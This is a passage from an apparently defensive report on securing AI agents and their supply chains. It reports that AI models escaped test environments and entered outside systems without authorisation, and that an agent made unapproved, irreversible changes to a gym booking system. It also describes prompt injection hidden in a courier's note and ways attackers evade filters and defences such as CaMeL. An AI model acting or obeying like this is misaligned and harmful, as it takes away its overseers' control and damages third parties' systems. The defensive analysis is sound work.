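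Permissions can also grow during a task. If a request fails because the token lacks a permission, the client should ask for a new token that covers the missing permission and everything it requested before. This preserves earlier permissions in long-running work (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*), but the agent may end up with much broader access than it started with, including permissions it no longer needs.

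### How many live servers follow the rules

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

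The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common kind, which affected 96.6% of the servers, involved registering unknown clients automatically. An attacker could often register their own return address and trick a user into sending an authorisation code there. The July version of the protocol discourages this form of registration but keeps it for compatibility.

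The 119 servers are not a fair sample. All of them supported automatic registration, and the researchers had to leave out 316 others because of strict company access controls. The excluded servers may well be safer.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. But the tests excluded servers that returned an authentication error, so the sample leans heavily towards open ones, and some of the 380 used other kinds of credential. *Rules Are Not Suggestions* (Dreyer, 2026) reports that 94% of 41,924 servers did not comply with the protocol. Dreyer works for a company that sells MCP hosting, and the failures include badly formatted tool definitions as well as security faults.

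There is less evidence on whether servers check that a token was meant for them. *EMA readiness* (2026) examined five business connectors, including those of Asana, Canva and Figma, and none advertised support for tokens limited to one service, though a server may enforce such a limit without advertising it. There also appears to be no public measurement of how many servers pass the tokens they receive on to other services. Zhou and colleagues tested for nine types of flaw, none of which covers this practice, and an outside scanner generally cannot see which token a server sends to the next service.

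Inconvenience probably explains much of the poor compliance. Dreyer counts three steps for setting up an API key and six for OAuth with automatic registration. A hosting company can do this work for its customers. Smithery, for example, puts a login gateway in front of every server it hosts, and Sohail thinks this default explains why none of them was open to anonymous visitors.

### Signatures, provenance records and inventories

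Controls on credentials do not help if Fernhill installs a malicious library, because the library runs with the assistant's powers. A signature lets Fernhill check who released the library file. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. Fernhill recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the check passes, someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly this file.

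Checking a release's signature does not show that the code is safe or that the key's rightful owner signed it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) notes in its guidance on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication. An intruder who takes over the release process, as happened at LiteLLM in October, can use it to sign a malicious version, which will pass every customer's check.

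A provenance record can sometimes help users detect a malicious release that a signature check would miss. For software, the record is a statement, signed by the build system, of which code it used and how it built the file. In the LiteLLM case, an accurate record would have named the lookalike repository, and users who accepted only builds from the genuine one could have rejected the release. The record would not have helped if the attacker had first changed the genuine repository or gained control of the build system.

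If the publisher releases the components and instructions, users can also check the build by rebuilding the file and comparing its hash with the published one. This is practical for some software, but for a large language model it could mean repeating the training.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that model developers sign each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and verify it before the next stage. It also recommends that they record the training data's sources, versions, hashes and any processing steps. Companies that download models can choose file formats that hold only data, so that loading a model does not run hidden code. The Australian guidance says such formats rarely have significant drawbacks. Because Fernhill rents its model, it would have to rely on its provider for all these protections.

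An inventory of components can shorten the search after an attack, though it does not block one. When a malicious release is discovered, Fernhill can look up whether any of its programs contain that version. Someone has to keep the list current, including the libraries that other libraries depend on.

Waiting before updating may be the easiest protection. The malicious LiteLLM releases stayed online for less than two hours each time, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept them out. The rule would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless Fernhill made exceptions, and it depends on someone else finding the malicious code within that day.

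### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Fernhill could scan the parcel tracker's answers for suspicious instructions before the model reads them, but attackers have repeatedly evaded such filters by adapting their text. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends filters but says input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

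A stronger approach is to design the system so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot control which actions the system takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL. In Fernhill's assistant, CaMeL would work as follows.

1. One model reads the customer's question but none of the outside text. It writes a short program that finds the order, asks the tracker for its status and replies to the customer.
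2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the tracker's answer arrives, a second model extracts the parcel's status. This model has no tools.
3. The software labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a set of rules. One rule might forbid refunds based on text from the tracker.

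A hidden instruction in the tracker's answer can make the second model report the wrong status, but it cannot add a refund to the program. The ordinary software prevents that even if neither model recognises the attack.

With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the rules, and CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks such as "do what this email asks" because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to read.

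The design relies on the user being trustworthy. That is reasonable for an employee's personal assistant but less reasonable for Fernhill, where a customer may be the attacker and the first model reads the customer's words directly. Fernhill would still need tokens that limit each customer to their own orders.

Later designs apply the same idea more widely. Fides, from researchers at Microsoft, lets an agent plan step by step while labels track which information is trustworthy and which is confidential. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes every possible branch of the task before the agent looks at anything. Agents with this protection kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without it. An attacker could not add new actions, but could still push the agent into the wrong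 branch by changing what appeared on the screen.

Labels are harder to preserve between companies. If the parcel tracker's agent summarises a courier's note and drops the label that marks it as a stranger's words, Fernhill receives text that seems to come from the tracking company. Fernhill can protect itself by treating everything from the tracker as untrusted, but then it cannot tell the tracking company's own data from the courier's comments. To preserve that distinction, both companies would have to use the same labels and keep them attached through every summary.

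### Separate environments and repeated checks

Some attacks will get past all of these controls, so Fernhill also needs to limit what a compromised component can access. It could run the library and outside tools in an isolated environment that contains no access tokens and can contact only a few approved addresses. The evidence for isolation is encouraging, since OpenClaw's isolation setting completely stopped the worm that Zhang and colleagues built.

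Isolation can also contain ordinary software flaws. Padilla found signs that an outsider could make 29 of the 414 tested servers contact any address the outsider chose. On a rented cloud machine, a request to one such address may return credentials for the company's account. Blocking that address at the network level protects the company even if the flaw remains.

The Model Context Protocol is less strict about servers that run on users' own computers, although it warns that they may have the same privileges as the AI application that starts them. The application must show the exact command and ask for approval before a one-click installation, but the protocol only recommends isolating the server. Strict isolation takes work to set up and can break useful features, such as a coding tool's access to the user's files.

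Even a well-isolated agent may keep outdated permissions. The joint guidance recommends a central service that checks every request, which would have caught the outdated spending limit in the hardware purchase.

Some services can verify a token's signature and expiry date themselves, but they will then accept a cancelled token until it expires. Others check with the authorisation server each time, which detects cancellation but adds a delay and stops working if that server fails. A company might use the first method for reading a parcel's status and the second for paying a refund.

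The service also has to check what the caller is asking for. Some MCP servers give each shopping cart or unfinished task a reference number, which the model sends back later. The protocol's security guidance forbids servers from treating the number as proof of identity and recommends tying it to the signed-in user.

### How far the reach shrinks at Fernhill

Suppose Fernhill has 50,000 customers and its assistant answers 600 questions about orders each day. An intruder goes unnoticed for three days at either the connector company or its logging firm. About 2% of the connector's requests cause an error report containing a token. In a separate attack, a courier's note contains hidden instructions. Each row below adds one control to those in the rows above.

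| Control added | Intruder at the logging firm | Intruder at the connector company | Hidden instruction in a courier's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 50,000 customer records | All 50,000 customer records | Any customer's record, and refunds |
| Access to orders only | Orders of 50,000 customers | Orders of 50,000 customers | Any customer's orders, and refunds |
| A short-lived token for each question, limited to one order | About 36 orders | About 1,800 orders | One order, and a refund on it |
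| Tokens bound to the connector's key | No orders | About 1,800 orders | One order, and a refund on it |
| Untrusted text kept away from refunds and other tools | No orders | About 1,800 orders | A false delivery status |

These invented figures illustrate how different controls stop different attacks. Limiting each token to one order has the largest effect on both intruders. Binding tokens to a key stops the thief at the logging firm but does little against someone who controls the connector company and can use its key. Only faster detection would reduce that last figure. It would fall to about 600 orders if the connector company removed the intruder after one day.

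The table assumes that the error reports contain no customer data apart from the tokens. It also covers only Fernhill. The bookshop and the tea merchant would remain exposed to the logging firm if their databases still accepted tokens from anyone who held them.

### Controls that work alone and controls that need both sides

Fernhill could introduce some of these protections this week, while others would need another company to change its software.

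| Control | What Fernhill can do alone | What the other side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities | Distinguish its own agents | Recognise those identities |
| Narrow permissions | Request less access | Offer narrower access |
| Short-lived tokens | Set lifetimes for its own services | Set lifetimes for theirs |
| Tokens bound to their holder | Little | Connector signs each request, database checks the signature |
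| No passing on of tokens | Apply the ban to its own servers | Apply it to theirs |
| Fixed versions and delayed updates | All of it | Nothing |
| Signatures and provenance records | Check those that exist | Publish them |
| Separation of untrusted text from tools | All of it | Nothing |
| Origin labels | Mark everything from a supplier as untrusted | Preserve more detailed labels |
| Isolation | Isolate its own systems | Isolate theirs |
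| Fresh permission checks | Check requests to its own services | Check requests to theirs |

The controls that Fernhill can adopt alone mainly protect it from what suppliers send, while those that suppliers must also adopt mainly protect what it has entrusted to them, such as access to its customer database. Reid and colleagues draw a similar division, in which controls become harder for a company to put in place as its agents deal more with outsiders.

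Controls that both sides must adopt spread slowly because the first company to adopt one may gain nothing. For example, a database company that supports tokens bound to a key gets no benefit until connectors start signing their requests. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that an AI application check a signed document from each MCP server before connecting. Public servers do not yet publish these documents, so the paper's interim solution is for the company running the application to sign its own list of approved servers.

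Fernhill could keep a list like that for the parcel tracker and a few other tools. It would have to examine each one itself, and its signature would show only that Fernhill had approved the server, not that the server was still safe. Fernhill has no similar workaround for the connector's token, because only the database company can decide whether to accept a stolen copy.

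## Who must do what once a component is compromised?

Suppose staff at the connector's logging firm discover that an intruder has copied access tokens from the error reports. They cannot cancel the tokens. The database company can, but it has seen only valid requests. Fernhill has to answer to the customers whose records the intruder may have read, although it has never heard of the logging firm. Neither Fernhill nor the database company can respond until the connector company tells them about the theft.

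A response has five steps, and at each one the company with the information may lack the power to use it.

| Step | Who is likely to have the information | Who can act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logging firm | Logging firm, inside its own systems | It finds the break-in but not the stolen tokens |
| Notice | Logging firm, then connector company | Fernhill and the other shops | Each company investigates before it warns the next |
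| Cut-off | Connector company, which knows what it stored | Database company | One overlooked credential keeps working |
| Tracing | Every company, for its own part | Whoever can get the others to share logs | Old logs expire |
| Recovery | Fernhill, which knows what its records should contain | Database company and connector company | They reconnect while the intruder is still inside |

### Detection in the Drift and Vercel cases

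The published dates show how long the steps took in two real responses. In the table, "supplier" means Salesloft in the Drift incident and Context.ai in the Vercel incident.

| Event | Drift, 2025 | Vercel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First intrusion at the supplier | 22 March | About February |
| Supplier detects a problem | 20 August, 151 days later | March, about a month later |
| Cancellation of stolen tokens | 20 August for Salesforce, 28 August for email | No published date |
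| Notice to affected companies | 23 August for Cloudflare and Workday, 3 days after detection | By 19 April for the first of Vercel's customers |
| Public account of the theft | 26 August, 6 days after detection | 19 April, 19 to 49 days after detection |
| Notice to Cloudflare's own customers | 2 September, 13 days after detection | Not applicable |
| End of the disruption | 16 September, when Drift came back online | 16 October, when Vercel closed the incident |

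The longest delay in the Drift case came before any known theft from a customer. The intruder was active for 139 days before the first exports on 8 August, and during that time probably only Salesloft had evidence of the intrusion. Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce tokens 12 days after those exports. Its first notice is undated on its own site, but PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft's Drift* dates it to 20 August, so the company seems to have acted on the day it found the problem.

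Context.ai noticed its intruder much sooner but did not learn that tokens had been stolen until Vercel told it on 19 April. Other companies may have had clues. Securonix (2026) notes that Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its store on 27 March, though the removal alone does not show that Google knew about the theft. If the customer's unconfirmed account is right, OpenAI warned of a leaked key nine days before Vercel's disclosure. Trend Micro advises security teams to treat such warnings as urgent, because the company that issued a key may discover it was stolen before the company that lost it does.

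### Notice that stops at the next company

Salesloft's notice of 20 August mentioned a "security issue" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not mention stolen data. Cloudflare had no reason to link the notice to its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it three days later.

The request to reconnect may also have come too early. According to Clari/Salesloft, Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. A customer that followed the first notice promptly would have given a new token to a product that investigators had not yet cleared. There is no public report that the intruder stole any of these new tokens.

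Some affected companies received no individual warning. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, investigated on its own after the public reports and found that the email connection had exposed one account. A company without the staff to investigate might never have learned that it was exposed.

Affected companies then had to warn their own customers. Cloudflare took ten days, partly because it first searched the stolen support cases for passwords and tokens. Workday urged all customers to replace any credentials they had shared in support cases, and promised individual notices to those whose secrets it found. The general warning would have caused unnecessary work for some customers, but it let the others act before Workday had finished its search. Workday also checked which of its own suppliers used Drift.

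### What European law requires companies to report

Three European laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. NIS2, a directive on cyber security, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026.

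| Law | First report to authorities | Fuller report | Final report | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | 72 hours after learning of it | One month after the fuller report | Without undue delay, where appropriate |
| DORA | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the fuller report | Without undue delay, if the incident affects clients' financial interests |
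| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after learning of a severe incident or an exploited flaw | 72 hours after learning of it | One month after the fuller report for an incident, or 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw | After learning of it, with no fixed number of hours |

The fixed deadlines all apply to reports to authorities. If NIS2 had applied to Salesloft, and the company had become aware of a significant incident on 20 August, its first report would have been due on 21 August, two days before Cloudflare heard anything. NIS2 would not have set a fixed deadline for telling Cloudflare.

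None of the three laws contains a general duty to warn every service that accepts a compromised company's tokens. A duty to warn customers would not have covered Google, which could cancel the stolen email tokens but, as Larsen and colleagues note, had never been a Drift customer.

European data protection law comes closer to requiring notice at each link in the chain. A company that handles personal data for another must report a breach to that company without undue delay, and the company in charge of the data usually has 72 hours to tell its regulator. The logging firm would therefore have to tell the connector company, which would have to tell Fernhill. But the duty covers only breaches of personal data, so it may not apply to a stolen token that the thief has not yet used. The law also sets no fixed number of hours for companies to notify each other, so several days could pass in a long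 chain before Fernhill's 72 hours began.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers poisoned software better, because its definition of a severe incident includes introducing malicious code into a product. The second of LiteLLM's two malicious releases, in October 2026, would meet that definition if the company counts as a manufacturer under the Act. Many online services fall outside the Act, and a retailer like Fernhill would probably fall outside NIS2 as well.

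### Attacks that take hours

In September 2026, Google researchers described a criminal group that used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials from other organisations. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, who expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to."

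Forty-eight such campaigns could run in a row in the 12 days between the first Drift exports and the cancellation of the Salesforce tokens, and 12 could run in the three days before Cloudflare heard about the theft. A company that learned of an attack as it began could meet the 24-hour deadline in NIS2 and still send its first report 18 hours after the agents had finished.

The comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, because six hours covers only the collection of credentials, which the criminals would still have had to use or sell. The Drift intruder also chose to move slowly. The theft at Cloudflare ended about four and a half days after the first sign-in, with a pause of nearly 48 hours in between, although the final export took just over three minutes. A faster attacker would leave less time for a warning but might be easier to notice.

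Vercel's chief executive strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack on the company, citing the attack's speed and the attacker's knowledge of Vercel. Trend Micro calls that kind of inference "inherently interpretive" and points out that ordinary scripts can explain some of the speed. Companies need to respond quickly in either case, because a script can copy a customer database as fast as an agent can.

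### Why cancelling one credential may not be enough

A user who suspects a break-in will probably change their password first. But connected apps use access tokens instead of the password, so the change usually doesn't cut off the apps or a thief who has copied a token. Gmail tokens are an exception, because under Google's rule they stop working when the password changes.

| Action | What it stops | What may still work |
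|---|---|---|
| Changing a password | Sign-ins with the old password | Tokens that apps already hold |
| Cancelling a refresh token | Requests for new access tokens | Existing access tokens, until they expire |
| Disabling an employee's central account | New sign-ins through that account | Sessions already open at other services |
| Deleting an account at a supplier | The supplier's normal use of stored keys | Copies of those keys in a thief's hands |

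*The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, a security blog post by Wes (2026), explains that many systems, often with different owners, may accept the same token. Defenders can disable an account or cancel a token and still leave the attacker with access elsewhere. The post discusses guidance that NIST (2026) finalised with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

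Salesloft cancelled all customers' Drift OAuth tokens by replacing the keys they depended on, which it managed centrally. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they had created themselves. Salesloft could not cancel those, so each of these customers had to sign in to each service, cancel the old key and create a new one.

Vercel's customers also had to replace their credentials after the theft of their environment variables. Vercel warned them that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, because a stolen database password would still work. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 such variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. At ten minutes each, replacing 1,500 would take 250 hours.

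*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single standard request that could reduce some of that work. It asks an authorisation server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. The proposal was a draft, due to expire in August 2026 unless renewed. The request would suit cases where an intruder has taken over a person's account. But if only Fernhill's connector were compromised, cancelling all the sales manager's tokens would also disconnect her other apps.

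### How one service can warn others

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets companies send such warnings automatically. One service, the transmitter, sends signed messages about security events to other services, called receivers, that have agreed to accept them. Suppose the company that manages sign-ins for Fernhill's staff learns that someone has stolen the sales manager's laptop.

1. It creates a message that identifies her account, the event and the time, and signs it.
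2. It sends the message to the database company and the other services she uses.
3. Each receiver checks the signature and finds her account in its own records.
4. The receiver ends her open sessions and, if its rules call for it, cancels her refresh tokens.

Two companion standards define the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes such as a cancelled session or a new credential, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers disabled accounts and compromised credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework and both companions in September 2025.

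Adoption was still patchy in 2026. WorkOS's *Continuous access evaluation and B2B SaaS. Here's what to build* (2026) reports that Okta can send CAEP messages and that Microsoft has its own version of continuous checking. Google Workspace began a closed test of a receiver in September 2025, and Google's developer guide still labels it beta. Keycloak, an open-source sign-in system, added an experimental transmitter in May 2026 but had not finished its receiver. WorkOS told developers that anyone building a receiver then would probably be among the first in their category.

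Services also need to interpret the messages in the same way. In July 2026, the OpenID Foundation began a public review of a profile for this purpose, but the working group decided on 15 September to revise the text and restart the review. According to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the new process requires reviews of 15 and 60 days, and the original plan allowed another 14 days for voting. On that schedule, the profile could not become final before mid-December.

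Shared Signals might have helped with the Drift tokens at services other than Salesforce. A message on 20 August could have prompted Google to cancel the email tokens eight days earlier than it did. But Salesloft would have needed an agreement with Google in advance and would have had to know that the email tokens were at risk. Shared Signals' common events also concern people's accounts and devices, whereas the compromised party here was a supplier's application. And a compromised transmitter could send false warnings that lock everyone out.

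### When to disconnect a hub

Salesforce disconnected Drift from Salesforce, Slack and its marketing product Pardot as a precaution. It then disconnected Salesloft's main product too, although Salesloft had seen no malicious activity there. Customers could not exchange records between the two systems for at least a week, until Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September. Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the main product. Disconnecting that product therefore may not have stopped any theft, but Salesforce could not have known that when it acted.

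One way to decide whether to disconnect a connector is to compare the expected harm from staying connected with the cost of an outage. Let P be the probability that the connector is compromised, H the harm an intruder would do per hour, and C the hourly cost of losing the connection. Disconnecting is worthwhile when P × H > C, or P > C/H. A shop with an H of £5,000 and a C of £200 should disconnect once it thinks the chance of a compromise is above 4%.

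For a hub with 1,000 such shops, an outage costs £200,000 an hour. If an intruder can attack only 50 shops at a time, the harm is £250,000 an hour, and the hub should wait until it is 80% sure before disconnecting. If automated agents can attack all 1,000 at once, the harm rises to £5 million an hour and the threshold falls back to 4%. Faster attacks therefore justify disconnecting a hub on weaker evidence.

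Weak evidence also produces many false alarms. Suppose a platform monitors 1,000 connectors, and one is compromised each year. Its detector has a 95% chance of catching that compromise, but it also falsely flags one connector in 1,000 each day. That makes 365 false alarms a year, so an alarm has about a 0.3% chance of being genuine. The platform would have to reduce false alarms to below 23 a year for automatic disconnection to make sense at the 4% threshold.

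These figures are invented, and the rule does not address who pays. Salesforce made the decision, but Salesloft and its customers bore much of the cost. A supplier that would lose its own revenue during an outage might wait too long to act.

A partial cut-off can reduce the harm from a wrong decision. The platform could block large exports while still allowing the connector to read one record at a time, or accept requests only from the connector's usual addresses. A block on exports would have stopped the job that copied Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes, although the intruder could have tried slower queries.

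### Tracing the intruder

Investigators need evidence from before the cut-off, and attackers try to remove it. The Drift intruder deleted the export job at Cloudflare, whose staff reconstructed the theft from other logs. Logs also expire. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace plans keep records of app permissions for six months by default. Under a six-month limit, records from the first day of the Drift intrusion would have expired around 22 September, eight days before Mandiant finished its investigation.

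A wider search can also turn up unrelated problems. When Vercel extended its review, it found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not appear to have started on its systems. It warned the owners. Without Vercel's logs, they could easily have blamed the wrong intruder and fixed the wrong weakness.

### Recovery, fallback modes and joint exercises

Reconnecting a service safely takes longer than just turning the connection back on. Cloudflare had disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, and it reconnected them one at a time with new secrets and stricter controls. Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile its records before restarting the exchange with Salesforce, because records in both systems had kept changing during the outage.

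Some actions are hard to reverse. In August 2026 an AI agent booked gym classes for its user by making unapproved changes in an Australian booking system, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that the agent could not undo this. No intruder was involved, but a compromised agent could do the same kind of damage, and only the gym or its booking company could repair it.

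A fallback mode lets a service keep doing part of its job without the suspect connection. During the Salesforce outage, Salesloft's customers could still make calls, send emails and import contacts from files, but they could not see current sales forecasts. Salesloft's AI agents worked from the last copy of the data. Fernhill's assistant could answer general questions and pass requests about orders to staff, with refunds switched off. Fernhill should agree the fallback mode with its suppliers in advance, including who can order the change and what evidence they need before they reverse it.

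Companies can find out whether such a plan works by rehearsing it together. CISA held exercises on AI security incidents with government agencies and companies in June and September 2024. It used them to develop a guide to sharing information, which it published in January 2025. DORA also allows financial firms that share a supplier to take part in a joint test of its security.

Fernhill's suppliers could run a smaller exercise with a harmless test token. On a Saturday night, the logging firm would report the token stolen, and the companies would time how long the warning took to reach Fernhill and how long the last copy of the token took to stop working. They would then declare the alarm false and practise reconnecting, since a company that knows it can restore service quickly has less reason to hesitate before cutting it off.

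## How can a common standard be enforced across companies and countries?

Fernhill can propose a joint exercise, but it cannot make the logging firm take part, the connector company sign its requests, or the database company reject copied tokens. A baseline binds these companies only if someone can check whether they meet it and penalize those that don't. Each of the four main ways to do this misses some services.

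| Means | Who checks | Penalty | Services that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulators, although many companies assess their own products first | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product | Those outside the law's definitions or its authorities' reach |
| Purchasing and contracts | The buyer, or an assessor it accepts | Damages or a lost contract | Suppliers too powerful to negotiate with, and often the suppliers' own suppliers |
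| Certification | An outside assessor, sometimes working only from the company's own answers | Loss of the certificate | Any company that never applies |
| Exclusion from a platform | The platform's operator | Loss of access to the platform's users or data | Services that can reach customers another way |

The four enforcement methods overlap in practice. Certification, for example, usually works only if a law, a buyer or a platform requires it, because a company that doesn't want a certificate otherwise loses nothing by not having one.

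### European law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, for instance by poisoning the training data or feeding the model deceptive inputs. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty has not started yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter; Article 15 is in section 2. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A stand-alone system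 already on the market by the first date must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Fernhill's assistant would not be covered even then, because selling bicycle parts is not a high-risk use. The recruiter's system that scores CVs would be covered, but in most high-risk categories the provider assesses its own system before selling it, and regulators can investigate later. Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Orrick notes that the office can carry out remote and on-site inspections. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a typical system built on a rented model.

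The Act states Article 15's goals in general terms and leaves the details to a technical standard. The two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, have published a draft, *prEN 18282* (2026). Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" (Data Protection Report, 2026), so a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The public enquiry on the draft ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC. AI standards can now skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) call an exceptional and temporary measure. If a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry can only be addressed in its next version.

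Critics often object that technology changes faster than standards, and the Act's history supports them. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol a few months after the AI Act came into force, and the protocol was widely used before anyone had finished the standard. Slow work on standards was also one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Keeping technical details out of the law makes them easier to update, but companies must wait for those details to learn what the law requires.

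The Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products, including ordinary software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, ship them with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also check any components they use from other suppliers. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some riskier types need an outside assessor. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can order a product off the market.

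The Act treats an online service as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. The Act generally doesn't cover services sold on their own. Fernhill's connector runs on the connector company's machines, so the Act probably wouldn't cover it. It probably wouldn't cover the volunteers' free library either, although any manufacturer that built the library into a product would have to check it.

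DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, goes further up the supply chain by letting European financial authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and supervise it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Supervisors can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to provide information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. If a supplier cooperates but rejects a recommendation, the penalty does not apply, but the authorities can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. Such an order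 would be hard to carry out against a cloud company that much of the banking system depends on, because the banks would suffer too.

### The American accord

The United States has no equivalent law for AI-enabled services. Its most prominent recent measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for the most advanced models. A company sets up internal controls, has a team check them, hires an outside auditor to assess them and puts an independent board committee in charge of the results.

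The signatories agreed on a timetable when they met administration officials on 3 December. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to hold the board committee's review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

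Part of the accord does concern other companies' systems, because the controls should stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. But each company writes its own internal standards, and the accord covers the models that the six signatories develop. Salesloft, Context.ai and Composio did not sign it, and the published commitments would not limit the tokens that such companies hold.

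Breaking the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding, Mascellino reports, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. An executive order from earlier in 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation. According to Newsday, it lets the government examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developers agree.

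The promises may still have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have met the accord could risk enforcement. American states also have security laws, but *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites research that found no consistent definition of "reasonable" security across those laws.

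### How the card networks made a standard binding

Contracts can enforce a common standard without a law, as they do in card payments. In 2004 the main card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, combined their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect the security of that data.

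Visa has contracts with banks, not directly with most shops, and the banks must make the shops they serve follow the standard. If a shop breaks the rules, Visa can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that still refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. The largest shops need a full assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

The standard also extends to suppliers. A shop must keep a list of the outside companies that handle card data for it, get them to accept responsibility in writing, and check at least once a year whether they comply. If access tokens had similar rules, the connector company would have to list its logging firm and check it. ETSI's AI standard, by contrast, only recommends making sure that suppliers follow the same rules.

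The card networks could impose all this because card payments have to pass through them and few shops can afford to refuse cards. The banks also had a reason to cooperate, since they bear much of the cost of fraud and of replacing stolen cards.

A compliant company can still be insecure. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. Within three months, attackers had used a refrigeration contractor's password to enter its network and steal about 40 million card numbers. Target later agreed to pay Visa's card issuers up to $67 million. After an earlier breach at a payment processor, a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of the attack. That record is weak evidence of how well the rules work if investigators can always find a broken rule after a breach.

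Some of the most useful changes reduced the amount of data that needed protection. Many shops no longer hold card numbers, because their payment company gives them a substitute number that is useless elsewhere. Similarly, binding a connector's tokens to their holder's key would make them useless to anyone without that key.

### Does certification reduce harm?

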